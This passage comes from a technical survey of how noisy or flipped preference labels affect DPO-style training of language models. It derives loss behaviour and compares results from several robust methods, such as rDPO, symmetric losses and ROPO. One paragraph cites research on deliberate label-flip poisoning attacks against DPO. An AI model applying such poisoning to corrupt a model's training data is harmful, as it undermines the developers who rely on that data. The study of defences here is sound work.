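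However, that average doesn't show which pairs have the wrong labels. Suppose the first response always comes from GPT-4. All the flips then fall on the 20 percent of pairs that GPT-4 should lose, and the labels on those pairs are wrong half the time. Swapping the responses after the rating doesn't repair these labels, so the developer has to shuffle the responses before raters see them. Then, if raters favor whichever response comes first, the better response is equally likely to be in either position, and every pair has the same flip rate of 25 percent. The theorem on random flips applies only in this case.

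Shuffling the answers removes a rater's bias towards a position but not a bias towards a style. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their method with a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. Shuffling can't make this rater's errors random. The rater is also wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better, which violates their requirement that both error rates stay below one half.

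### Why a correct ranking is enough to improve a model

The second part of SymPO's theory shows that a reward r improves the language model if it ranks responses correctly. RLHF multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With a correct ranking, better responses get larger multipliers, so probability moves to them from worse ones. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference model, between the true reward and the ratio π/π₀. This covariance is positive because the two rise together.

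"Improvement" here only means doing better than the reference model. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference model and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 5, for an average of 2. With β = 1, training on the true rewards raises the average to 4.90. Training on a reward model's scores of 0, 1 and 1.1, which give the same ranking, raises it only to 2.64.

To guarantee a correct ranking, Nishimori and colleagues assume that the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward, which rules out circular preferences. Every pair must have some chance of appearing in the data, and the reference model must give every response some probability. They also assume unlimited data and label flips that do not depend on the pair. They acknowledge that this last assumption is unrealistic, because raters are more likely to mislabel similar responses than very different ones.

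The guarantee covers many losses besides symmetric ones, including the logistic loss, but the reward model must be able to reach the lowest possible loss on all pairs at once. Under the sigmoid loss, any correctly ordered reward gets arbitrarily close to that minimum as it is scaled up. Under the logistic loss, random flips can make it impossible to reach the minimum on every pair, as they did for A, B and C with true margins of 3, 3 and 6. The unhinged loss has no lower bound. If a developer limits rewards to a fixed range, minimizing the unhinged loss gives the same top reward to every response that wins more than half of its comparisons, so the full ranking is lost.

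### What happens to strength of preference

If a share q of recorded labels favors A, and p is the model's probability for A, the expected sigmoid loss is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q − (2q − 1)p

The expected loss is a straight line in p. Whenever the vote share q exceeds one half, the loss is lowest at p = 1, which requires an unlimited margin. Vote shares of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore have the same target, whereas the logistic loss would fit margins of 0.04 and 4.6. The ramp loss stops falling at a margin of 1, but at the same point for both vote shares. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a developer cannot recover the vote share from the fitted margin under any symmetric loss.

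Early stopping preserves some of the difference between the pairs, because the average pull on a margin is (2q − 1)p(1 − p), which is 49 times as strong for the 0.99 pair as for the 0.51 pair at the same margin. If the two pairs are isolated, start at a margin of zero, and move at the speed of their average pull, the 0.51 pair is at 0.06 when the 0.99 pair reaches 2. After 10,000 units of time, the 0.51 pair is at 5.2 and the 0.99 pair is at 9.2, so the model is more than 99 percent sure about both. How much we can learn about the raters from the margins therefore depends on the number of training steps and the strength of regularization.

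Losing the probabilities does the most harm in RLHF with a penalty and in DPO-style training, because both use the size of the margin between responses as well as their order. In these methods, a 51–49 split among raters over a matter of taste can shape the model almost as much as a factual error that nearly every rater notices.

Another drawback is that a nonnegative symmetric loss can't be convex, and *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that this can make it hard to optimize. As with Dr. DPO, a confidently wrong model learns slowly from correct labels.

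### ROPO's mixture and its filter

*ROPO* combines the two losses. Writing L(m) for the logistic loss, its loss is

4α/(1 + α)² · ( L(m) + α · σ(−m) )

With the default α = 14, this loss is about 0.25 times the logistic loss plus 3.5 times the sigmoid loss. The weights on the reference pairs are 0.31, 1.00 and 0.07. The small logistic part makes the best margins finite again, at 0.32 for a vote share of 0.51, 3.0 for 0.70 and 7.3 for 0.99. *ROPO* gives a similar reason for keeping the logistic part, which is that softer probabilities might stop a model from discriminating against minorities.

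After each round of training, the method removes the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes three new responses to each removed pair's prompt. The method pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. Nobody checks that the original response is better. The added pair also probably teaches the model little, because a low loss means that the model already ranks the original response higher.

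*ROPO* argues that the sigmoid loss makes filtering more reliable. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0 or 1, so flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones as long as the model is within 50 percentage points of the optimum. Under DPO, if raters split 60–40 and 30 percent of labels are flipped, the model would have to be within 4 points. But *ROPO*'s theorem treats every label that goes against the majority as noise. On a 60–40 pair, that includes the honest votes of four raters in ten, which the filter cannot distinguish from mistakes. The filter also removes a fixed 20 percent of labels, so if only 5 percent are flipped, at least three quarters of the labels it removes are correct.

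### Does the sigmoid loss redescend?

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier variant of DPO redescends, but their comparison table omits both the sigmoid loss and ROPO.

Under the Hölder-DPO paper's theorem, influence is proportional to the average gradient on flipped pairs. The sigmoid loss has gradient weight p(1 − p), the same expression the paper derives for Hölder-DPO with γ = 1. This weight goes to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity, so the sigmoid loss meets the paper's definition. ROPO's mixture does not, because its logistic part keeps the weight of a contradicted pair from falling below about 0.25.

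Symmetry and redescending are separate properties of a loss. Symmetry makes random label flips cancel on average across many pairs, and redescending limits the damage from any single label that the model strongly contradicts. The unhinged loss has only the first property, because it gives every pair a weight of 1, and the Brier score has only the second.

The theorem for the sigmoid loss requires clean training to end at finite parameters where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A flexible model trained with the sigmoid loss alone has no such endpoint, because its margins keep growing. Adding regularization can create one, and so can using a model too limited to order every pair correctly. Hölder-DPO also requires one of these remedies at its default γ = 2, because it too increases the margin in favor of the majority's choice without limit for every pair.

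## What happens when labels are flipped at random

The algebra implies that when labels are flipped at random, the rDPO correction restores the clean margins, label smoothing (cDPO) shrinks them even more than plain DPO does, and a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid keeps the ranking without needing the flip rate. To test this, researchers reverse the labels on a random share of pairs, train the same model with several losses, and compare the results. In most of these experiments, rDPO and the sigmoid loss beat DPO, but smoothing doesn't. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the flips, because a single value of β does not suit every loss equally.

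### How quickly DPO gets worse

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much label noise harms plain DPO on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels and treated its judgments as correct. They then generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter model, paired the responses at random, labeled the pairs with the reward model, and corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of the labels. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from.

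When the flip rate was below 30 percent, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped somewhat with 45 percent of labels flipped, but at 50 percent, where the labels are random, the trained model did worse than the model it started from. *ROPO* quotes a 30-point drop in win rate for 10 points of noise, a figure that comes from the range above 40 percent.

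The curve steepens because flips multiply every difference in recorded vote shares by 1 − 2ε. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10 percent removes a fifth of the signal. Raising it from 30 to 40 percent halves what is left, and raising it from 40 to 45 percent halves it again.

Stronger regularization did not reduce the damage. A larger β sometimes increased it, and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, clearly made it worse.

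### The original tests of rDPO and ROPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. The model continued each review from its first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored the result. They dropped every pair whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 pairs for training, and flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for the hinge loss, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

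The standard deviations printed beside these averages seem to describe the spread among reviews, not among training runs. DPO's 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is almost exactly what you get if 88 percent of reviews score 1 and the rest score 0. DPO's average went from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400 and back up to 0.88 at step 600. With swings that large, I would trust rDPO's lead but not the order of the other four.

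Smoothing did better in a second experiment on the same reviews, in which Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used it for reinforcement learning. The final score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction.

*ROPO* reports a broader test, with two 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral and Llama 2), three datasets, flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 percent, and GPT-4 as the judge. On Reddit summaries, Mistral trained with the full ROPO method beat the dataset's chosen summaries 79.0 percent of the time without flips and 75.8 percent with 40 percent of labels flipped. With DPO, the win rate fell from 63.0 to 49.6 percent. The full ROPO method also filters and adds pairs, so its 16-point lead without flips is weak evidence about the loss.

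An ablation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with AI-scored responses, isolates the loss. The win rates are for Mistral against an older OpenAI model:

| Training | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Full method | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of a little over one point. Only the gain at 40 percent flips stands out, and even that is only about twice its standard error. The paper calls the filter its most effective part, but at 40 percent flips the filter adds 1.7 points and the loss adds 3.7. The DPO score without flips comes from another team's published model, so the first column is the least reliable.

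The same paper does not discuss a pattern in its rDPO results. Without flips, rDPO scored below DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. It scored above DPO in three of them with 20 percent flips and in all six with 40 percent. This is what we would expect if rDPO's assumed flip rate was too high for the original data and closer to the truth once many labels were wrong. The assumed rate must have been positive, because rDPO with a rate of zero is the same as DPO, and the two scored differently without flips. cDPO has no such pattern. At 40 percent flips, it scored below DPO on every dataset with Mistral and above it on every dataset with Llama 2.

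### SymPO on digits and on a language model

Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses first on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit is the better one. They trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes and averaged its accuracy on new pairs over five runs:

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
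| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

At the higher flip rates, the sigmoid and ramp losses do 10 to 13 points better than the logistic loss. Accuracy drops least with the unhinged loss, but it also starts lowest, as expected of a loss that is robust to flips but fits clean data poorly.

A hundred passes through the data are enough for a network to memorize wrong labels, but language models rarely train that long on preferences. In their second test, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's HH dialogues or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's responses with reference responses on 1,024 prompts.

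With 40 percent of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5 to 79.6 percent on HH and from 60.3 to 55.5 percent on UltraFeedback. The sigmoid loss's win rate fell from 85.8 to 82.1 percent and from 63.3 to 60.7 percent. The ramp loss, which did best on digits, matched DPO on HH (79.7 percent) and beat it by four points on UltraFeedback (59.5 percent). These gaps are much smaller than on digits. The tables have no row for the model before preference training, so part of each score may not depend on the labels.

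Each win rate is an average over ten random seeds, but the seeds are for sampling responses, so the average doesn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. The results without flips happen to provide a check, because Nishimori and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and both reduce to DPO when that rate is zero. The three scored 84.5, 84.3 and 84.4 percent on HH, and 60.3, 60.2 and 60.4 percent on UltraFeedback. If these were separate training runs, training is quite repeatable, at least on the same data, and the sigmoid loss's lead is probably real.

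When labels were flipped, neither cDPO nor rDPO beat DPO by more than a tenth of a point. The rDPO result may be an artifact, because the loss formula in the paper's appendix adds the term for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. That makes the loss equal to label smoothing multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε), so if the code matches the formula, the experiment never tested rDPO. The printed cDPO formula has its two weights swapped, but that must be a misprint. With those weights and no flips, the model would have learned to prefer the rejected responses, yet cDPO matched DPO in that condition.

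### Three losses on the same flipped labels

The most useful comparison of DPO, cDPO and rDPO comes from Luo and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for methods that estimate the reliability of each pair. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with β = 0.01, using three random seeds for each method and flip rate, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels for the same two epochs, so a win rate of 50 percent means the model matches clean-label DPO. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the trained model's margins order correctly.

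| Flip rate | Win rate: DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Accuracy: DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 64.3 |

rDPO recovers most of the win rate lost to flipped labels when 10 percent are flipped, and about a third of it when 30 percent are. cDPO has a lower win rate than training with no correction. Win rates vary by roughly one point between seeds, which is too little to change the order of the three losses.

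The ranking by accuracy is reversed, with cDPO first and rDPO last at every flip rate. DPO's accuracy is 66.7 percent without flips, and flipping 30 percent of labels lowers that by 1.4 points and its win rate by 15.5 points. This follows from the algebra, because random flips mostly shrink margins without reversing them, and a smaller margin changes how the model writes but not its accuracy.

To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues ran a simulation in the same paper. They generated labels from a linear reward with known weights, flipped some at random, and tuned each method's flip rate on clean validation labels. At 20 percent flips, the relative error of the fitted weights was 0.56 for DPO, 0.61 for cDPO, 0.30 for rDPO and 0.29 for the exact likelihood. The angle between fitted and true weights, which determines the ranking, was nearly the same for every method. The simulation used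 Gaussian features, for which random flips leave the direction of the fit unbiased, so its results don't extend to harder cases such as Long and Servedio's.

Training time mattered more than a moderate number of flips. DPO had a win rate of 37.8 percent after one epoch with clean labels and 41.7 percent after two epochs with a fifth of the labels flipped. After one epoch the three losses performed about equally, with win rates over the three flip rates averaging 30.0 percent for DPO, 30.4 for rDPO and 29.3 for cDPO. A second epoch improved all three. In *ROPO*, by contrast, extra epochs hurt DPO when some labels were wrong. On summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8 percent after the first epoch to 48.6 after the third. Unlike the Qwen models, the Mistral models had apparently learned enough to start memorizing the wrong labels.

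### The studies side by side

The table shows results at the highest flip rate in each study. Judges and opponents differ, so results are comparable only within a row. The first row reports a sentiment score, and the others report win rates in percent.

| Study | Model and data | Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid or ROPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2-large, film reviews | 40% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | not tested |
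| *ROPO* | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | not tested |

Developers adopted cDPO as a remedy for random flips, but it brings little or no improvement in any row. rDPO helps clearly in two rows, slightly in one, and not at all in the two where the formula is in doubt. The sigmoid and ROPO losses perform best wherever they were tested.

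Dr. DPO was still more accurate than DPO when 40 percent of the labels were flipped. In Fujisawa and colleagues' flip test, Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate depended heavily on the method's exponent.

### A different β in disguise

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute rDPO's success to its larger gradients. When 40 percent of labels are flipped, rDPO's gradient weight on a pair with a margin of 0 is 2.5, compared with 0.5 for DPO and 0.1 for cDPO. On average, rDPO therefore moves the model in the right direction faster. If larger gradients were the only reason for its success, raising DPO's learning rate would give DPO the same benefit.

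Multiplying a preference loss by a constant probably has little effect on language model training, because Adam and similar optimizers divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. The one-epoch results of Luo and colleagues fit this. At 30 percent flips, the initial gradient weights were 1.25 for rDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 0.2 for cDPO, but the win rates were close, at 26.8, 26.4 and 25.7 percent.

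The optimizer does not cancel differences in how quickly the pull weakens as the margin grows. Near a margin of zero, each smooth loss acts like a squared loss whose penalty strength is β times |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|. DPO, cDPO and rDPO all have a second derivative of ¼ at zero, but their slopes differ, which gives these ratios:

- DPO: ½
- cDPO: ½ ÷ (1 − 2ε)
- rDPO: ½ × (1 − 2ε)

At 30 percent flips, cDPO with β = 0.01 therefore starts out like DPO with β = 0.025, and rDPO starts out like DPO with β = 0.004. The ratio is 1/16 for ROPO's loss and zero for the sigmoid loss, so the penalty limits these two even less. Ordering the losses by this ratio nearly reproduces their ranking in the table.

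rDPO's correction is still sound. Random flips multiply the best margins under a squared loss by 1 − 2ε, and multiplying β by the same factor is the right response. But while margins are small, a developer could get much the same benefit from plain DPO with a smaller β, without estimating the flip rate. When Tang and colleagues tuned β separately for each loss, on summaries without added flips, the losses performed about equally. Nishimori and colleagues instead used β = 0.1 for every loss, and Luo and colleagues used 0.01. One run of plain DPO with β = 0.004 on Luo and colleagues' data with 30 percent flips would show how much of rDPO's 5.5-point lead remains. The same goes for the sigmoid loss.

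A small β also makes strongly contradicted pairs rare. At β = 0.01, a pair reaches a margin of −4 only if training shifts the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities by 400 against the label, ten times as much as at β = 0.1. If hardly any pairs reach such margins, an experiment won't show the difference between a loss that ignores strongly contradicted pairs and one that weights them heavily. A redescending loss could then look no better than DPO, or better for reasons unrelated to redescending.

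### Labels that were wrong already

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments even when no labels are flipped. One explanation is that the original labels contain errors. The digit labels certainly do, because Nishimori and colleagues drew them from the Bradley-Terry model with the digit as the reward. Under that model, a 3 loses to a 2 about 27 percent of the time. If all ten digits are equally common, about 9 percent of the "clean" labels favor the smaller digit.

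The share can be much higher for text. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label 300,000 pairs of responses, first by always picking the response with the higher reward and then by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling alone reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, close to the share Sun and colleagues calculated for responses whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues' settings imply that the share for their own reward models is between 20 and 25 percent for summaries and between 25 and 30 percent for dialogue. These percentages depend on the scale of each model's rewards, which is partly arbitrary.

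Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. They trained smaller reward models on the labels with the logistic loss, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and scored the picks with the large model. With clean labels, the gain grew in proportion to √(log M), up to a constant. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation with clean labels and 95.1 percent with sampled labels. The models therefore still learned from data in which a third of the labels were "wrong", which is unsurprising because these are the errors the logistic loss assumes. The good fit does not mean that the noise was harmless, because a lower curve of the same shape would fit equally well.

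Wrong labels of this kind also affect how much random flipping raises the total error rate. If a share e of labels is already wrong and a researcher flips a share ε at random, the total share of wrong labels becomes e + ε(1 − 2e), because some flips correct a wrong label. With 33.6 percent already wrong, flipping 20 percent raises the total only to about 40 percent. Two studies that both report "20 percent flips" may therefore have different total error rates and be at quite different points on Gao and colleagues' curve.

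Still, I doubt that existing errors explain all of the sigmoid loss's lead. On UltraFeedback it beat DPO by 3.0 points without flips and by 5.2, 5.8 and 5.2 points at 20, 30 and 40 percent, so more than half of the lead was there before any labels were flipped. DPO lost 3.3 points when Nishimori and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels. By that measure, about 30 percent of the original labels would have to be randomly wrong to explain a 3-point gap. On HH the lead without flips was 1.3 points, which an error rate of about 10 percent could explain, and that is easier to believe. ROPO's loss on its own showed no advantage on unflipped UltraFeedback, though that comparison used a borrowed baseline.

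The evidence from rDPO is no clearer. On HH dialogues without added flips, Chowdhury and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B using rDPO with an assumed flip rate of 10 percent improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2 percent, against 45.8 for DPO and 39.2 for cDPO. That could mean the dialogues contain slips, but a slightly smaller effective β for rDPO and a slightly larger one for cDPO would produce the same pattern.

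### Who judges the winner

All of the win rates in these studies come from judgments made by models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments and in the film-review test, the model that made the labels is also the judge. This is the cleanest setup for studying flips, but it measures how well training recovers the labeler's preferences, not whether people would like the result.

When the judge and the labels come from different sources, flipping labels can raise a model's score. Nishimori and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini which response was more helpful, including on HH, where some labels reward a response for being harmless. A correct label that favors a refusal may teach the model to respond in ways this judge scores lower, so flipping that label could raise the score. Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO had a higher win rate with 40 percent of the labels flipped than with none flipped. A judge biased toward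 long answers can also distort comparisons between losses, because losses differ in how much they lengthen the model's answers and the judge will favor the one that lengthens them most.

Measuring accuracy on clean labels doesn't require a judge, but it misses how flips change the size of margins, as cDPO's results in Luo and colleagues' study show. A flip experiment should report both accuracy and margin size, along with how far each model has moved from the reference.

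### The same damage, a different remedy

When researchers flip labels at random, they know exactly which labels are wrong and can change how many are wrong while holding everything else fixed. This makes random flipping a good way to check the algebra behind a loss. It also suits rDPO and symmetric losses unusually well, because their guarantees assume exactly this kind of error. In Luo and colleagues' study, rDPO even received the true flip rate.

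Gao and colleagues found some evidence that random flips can stand in for other errors. They compared random flips with Bradley-Terry sampling at various temperatures and with a reward model whose scores had Gaussian noise added. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same damage. But this is weaker evidence than it seems. At low error rates, errors do little harm, so any difference between the types would be small. And to reach a 40 percent error rate on summaries, they had to raise the Bradley-Terry temperature to 3.9. At that temperature, even a reward gap of 4 produces the wrong label about a quarter of the time, so the errors were no longer confined to near-ties and resembled random flips.

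Gao and colleagues tried to remove label errors by keeping only pairs with a large reward gap, whichever response the label favored. When labels were flipped at random, this did not lower the error rate or improve the model, because a clear pair was as likely to be mislabeled as a close one. Under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise, filtering with a confidence threshold of 80 percent consistently improved the model even though it discarded more than half of the data, because most of the errors were in the discarded near-ties.

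## When errors depend on the pair

Raters' errors are spread less evenly across pairs than random flips would be, so four recent methods estimate how far to trust each label. These estimates are most likely to work when they use information besides the model's margin, such as the text or the rater's identity. A method that uses only the margin cannot correct a bias the model has already learned from its raters, and may strengthen it.

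### Why flip rates differ between pairs

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, see no grounds for assuming that the chance of an error is unrelated to the content. Long responses take more effort to compare, and text to which a language model assigns low probability is often hard for people to follow. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, name length and confident wording as superficial cues that sway labels. Raters also mislabel pairs of similar responses more often than pairs of very different ones.

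Errors that concentrate on near-ties are a milder problem than errors tied to a surface feature, which favor a particular kind of response. If the flip rate depends only on the size of the true margin and stays below one half, the better response still wins most of the recorded votes. These errors change the shape of the link function, but they don't favor any particular kind of response.

### A lean towards longer answers

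Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and a response that is one point more accurate has a true margin of 1, so it wins 73 percent of clean votes. The more accurate response is also one point longer in half of the pairs and one point shorter in the other half. Now suppose length sways some raters, so that whenever a rater would have picked the shorter response, the label has a 20 percent chance of going to the longer one instead. No label changes in the other direction, and the average flip rate is 10 percent.

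The more accurate response then wins 78.5 percent of recorded votes when it is longer and 58.5 percent when it is shorter. If the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length, training with the logistic loss on unlimited data gives accuracy a weight of 0.82 and length a weight of 0.48, even though these raters don't value length. Random flips at the same average rate would have given weights of 0.78 and 0.

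| Loss (ε = 0.1 where needed) | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Length ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss above, clean labels | varies | 0 | 0 |
| DPO or Brier | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Exact likelihood or rDPO | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| IPO | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

All of these losses rank a response above the other in its pair when it is one point less accurate but two points longer. The correction for random flips correctly increases the accuracy weight, but it increases the length weight slightly more.

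A developer who knew the pattern of errors could correct for it. Natarajan and colleagues' correction allows a separate flip rate for each class, and sorting every pair by length creates two classes. With flip rates of 0 and 20 percent, the correction gives weights of 1 and 0. But the developer cannot learn those rates from the recorded votes, because raters who make no errors and value a point of length at 0.48 would produce the same votes. To distinguish a bias from a real preference, the developer needs other evidence, such as pairs with a known right answer in which the shorter response is correct half the time.

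The average rate also doesn't show how much each flip matters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study deliberately flipped labels. In the simple models they analyze, a flip shifts the gradient in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. A few flips on pairs with large differences can therefore do more harm than the average rate suggests.

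### The chance that a label is right

One formula connects the new methods with the fixed losses. Let p = σ(m) be the model's probability for the recorded label, and let k be the chance that the label is right. The gradient weight is

g(m) = k − p

DPO sets k to 1, and label smoothing sets it to 1 − ε for every pair. The exact likelihood calculates it with Bayes' rule:

k = (1 − ε)p / ( (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) )

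A method that trusts some labels more than others has to replace the single ε with something that varies, or set k directly.

### Errors explained by the text or the rater

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts ε from features of the pair with a logistic regression:

ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

The vector h holds six features. They are the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them for response length, the model's log-probability and the DPO reward. The regression learns the weights ω during training, and ε then goes into the exact likelihood.

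If ε exceeds one half, k falls below p and the gradient weight turns negative, so the pair pushes the model away from its recorded label. At ε = 0.9, the weights on the contradicted, ambiguous and agreeing pairs are −0.02, −0.40 and −0.12. FA-DPO can therefore train on the reverse of a suspicious label, whereas a redescending loss can only ignore it.

With this flexibility, the likelihood stays the same if every preference in the model reverses and every ε becomes 1 − ε, so the starting point determines which of the two solutions training finds. That may be one reason FA-DPO needs an initial phase that trains the flip model before training alternates between the two models. On a version of Anthropic's dialogues with 20 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99 percent with this phase and 77 to 85 percent without it.

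To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a logistic flip model from the same kinds of features and flipped the label of every pair with a predicted flip probability of at least 0.8. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, Llama-3.1-8B ordered 65.0 percent of clean test pairs correctly after DPO, 66.6 percent after ROPO and 78.9 percent after FA-DPO. Its win rate over the model before preference training was 56.1 percent with DPO and 68.5 percent with FA-DPO. For the smaller Pythia-1B, DPO's accuracy fell from 61.8 percent at 10 percent flips to 51.9 percent at 40 percent. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent random flips had lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The models and data differ, but the contrast fits the theory that pair-dependent flips damage the ranking as well as the size of the margins.

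The test suits FA-DPO very well because the learned flip model and the true one were both logistic regressions on overlapping features. They could not match exactly, since Xu and colleagues restricted the learned model to length features. Their proof that the method recovers the clean solution also assumes that the flip model is correct.

The features also stay the same if the two responses are swapped. In the example where raters lean towards longer answers, every pair has a length difference of one point, so FA-DPO's length features cannot distinguish the pairs in which the shorter response is better. Most of the flips occur in those pairs.

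*RE-PO* (2025) attributes errors to the rater instead. Each rater has a reliability η, the probability that their label reports the true preference, so ε = 1 − η for all of that rater's labels. Training alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximization:

1. Calculate k for every label from the current model and the rater's η.
2. Hold k fixed and train on k · L(m) + (1 − k) · L(−m), where L is the logistic loss. Then re-estimate η, whose best value is the rater's average k.

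The loss in step 2 is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair. Just after step 1, its gradient weight equals that of the exact likelihood with ε = 1 − η. If all labels come from one source, as when a single AI model rates every response, RE-PO estimates one flip rate for the whole dataset. With several raters, it can reduce the influence of those who often disagree with the model being trained. This would help correct for a preference for longer responses if only some raters had it, but would help much less if they all did.

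*RE-PO* proves that its procedure recovers each rater's true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and trained on the full dataset at once. Assuming perfect calibration removes most of the difficulty, because a perfectly calibrated model already predicts how careful raters would vote. In the paper's experiments, the method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0 percent.

### Errors inferred from the margin

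PLC-DPO, short for posterior label correction, sorts labels into clean, flipped and tied. It first standardizes the margin, z = (m − mean)/(standard deviation), using running estimates from recent batches. The weights of the three states are proportional to

- clean: c₁ · e^(z/τ₁)
- flipped: c₂ · e^(−z/τ₁)
- tied: c₃ · e^(−|z|/τ₂)

where the constants c and τ are settings. A clean label gets the logistic loss L(m) and a flipped one gets L(−m). A tied one gets log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero. PLC-DPO averages the three losses by their weights and blends the result with plain DPO, giving DPO a larger share when no state clearly dominates. Apart from the tied state and the blending, the gradient weight is again k − p, with the clean weight as k.

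Once training has raised the average margin, subtracting the mean can give a pair a negative z even though the model agrees with its label. Suppose the mean, the standard deviation and all the settings equal 1. A pair with a margin of 0.5 then gets a flipped weight of 0.58 and a clean weight of 0.21. Blending with DPO reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Luo and colleagues' method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives each pair its own reliability w, which takes the place of 1 − ε in the exact likelihood. Without a constraint, the model could fit any label by treating it as flipped, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for every w below 1. With u = −log w, the penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and constant after that. The first part keeps most weights at exactly 1. The constant part keeps the penalty finite even at w = 0, where the label is treated as completely reversed.

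The method divides margins by a robust measure of their spread but doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative z always means disagreement. After an initial DPO fit, the first update leaves w at 1 unless z is below a cut of −c. For pairs beyond the cut, Luo and colleagues' formula simplifies to

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|))

The language-model test used c = 0.85, which gives w = 0.91 at z = −1 and 0.66 at z = −2. Repeated updates lower w further, but the test's other setting keeps it from falling below 0.54. At w = 0.54, an ambiguous pair has a gradient weight of 0.04, compared with 0.50 in DPO. In that test, RW-DPO could therefore reduce a label's effect almost to zero but could not reverse it.

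PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both calculate k using only the pair's margin, the scale of the other margins and, in RW-DPO, the pair's earlier weight. At any given scale, they therefore behave much like a redescending loss, except that some settings allow the weight to become negative. Their main practical advantage over a fixed loss is that the scale adapts during training. With β = 0.01, few pairs would ever reach a margin of −4, but some will always be several standard deviations from the rest.

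### What one label can reveal

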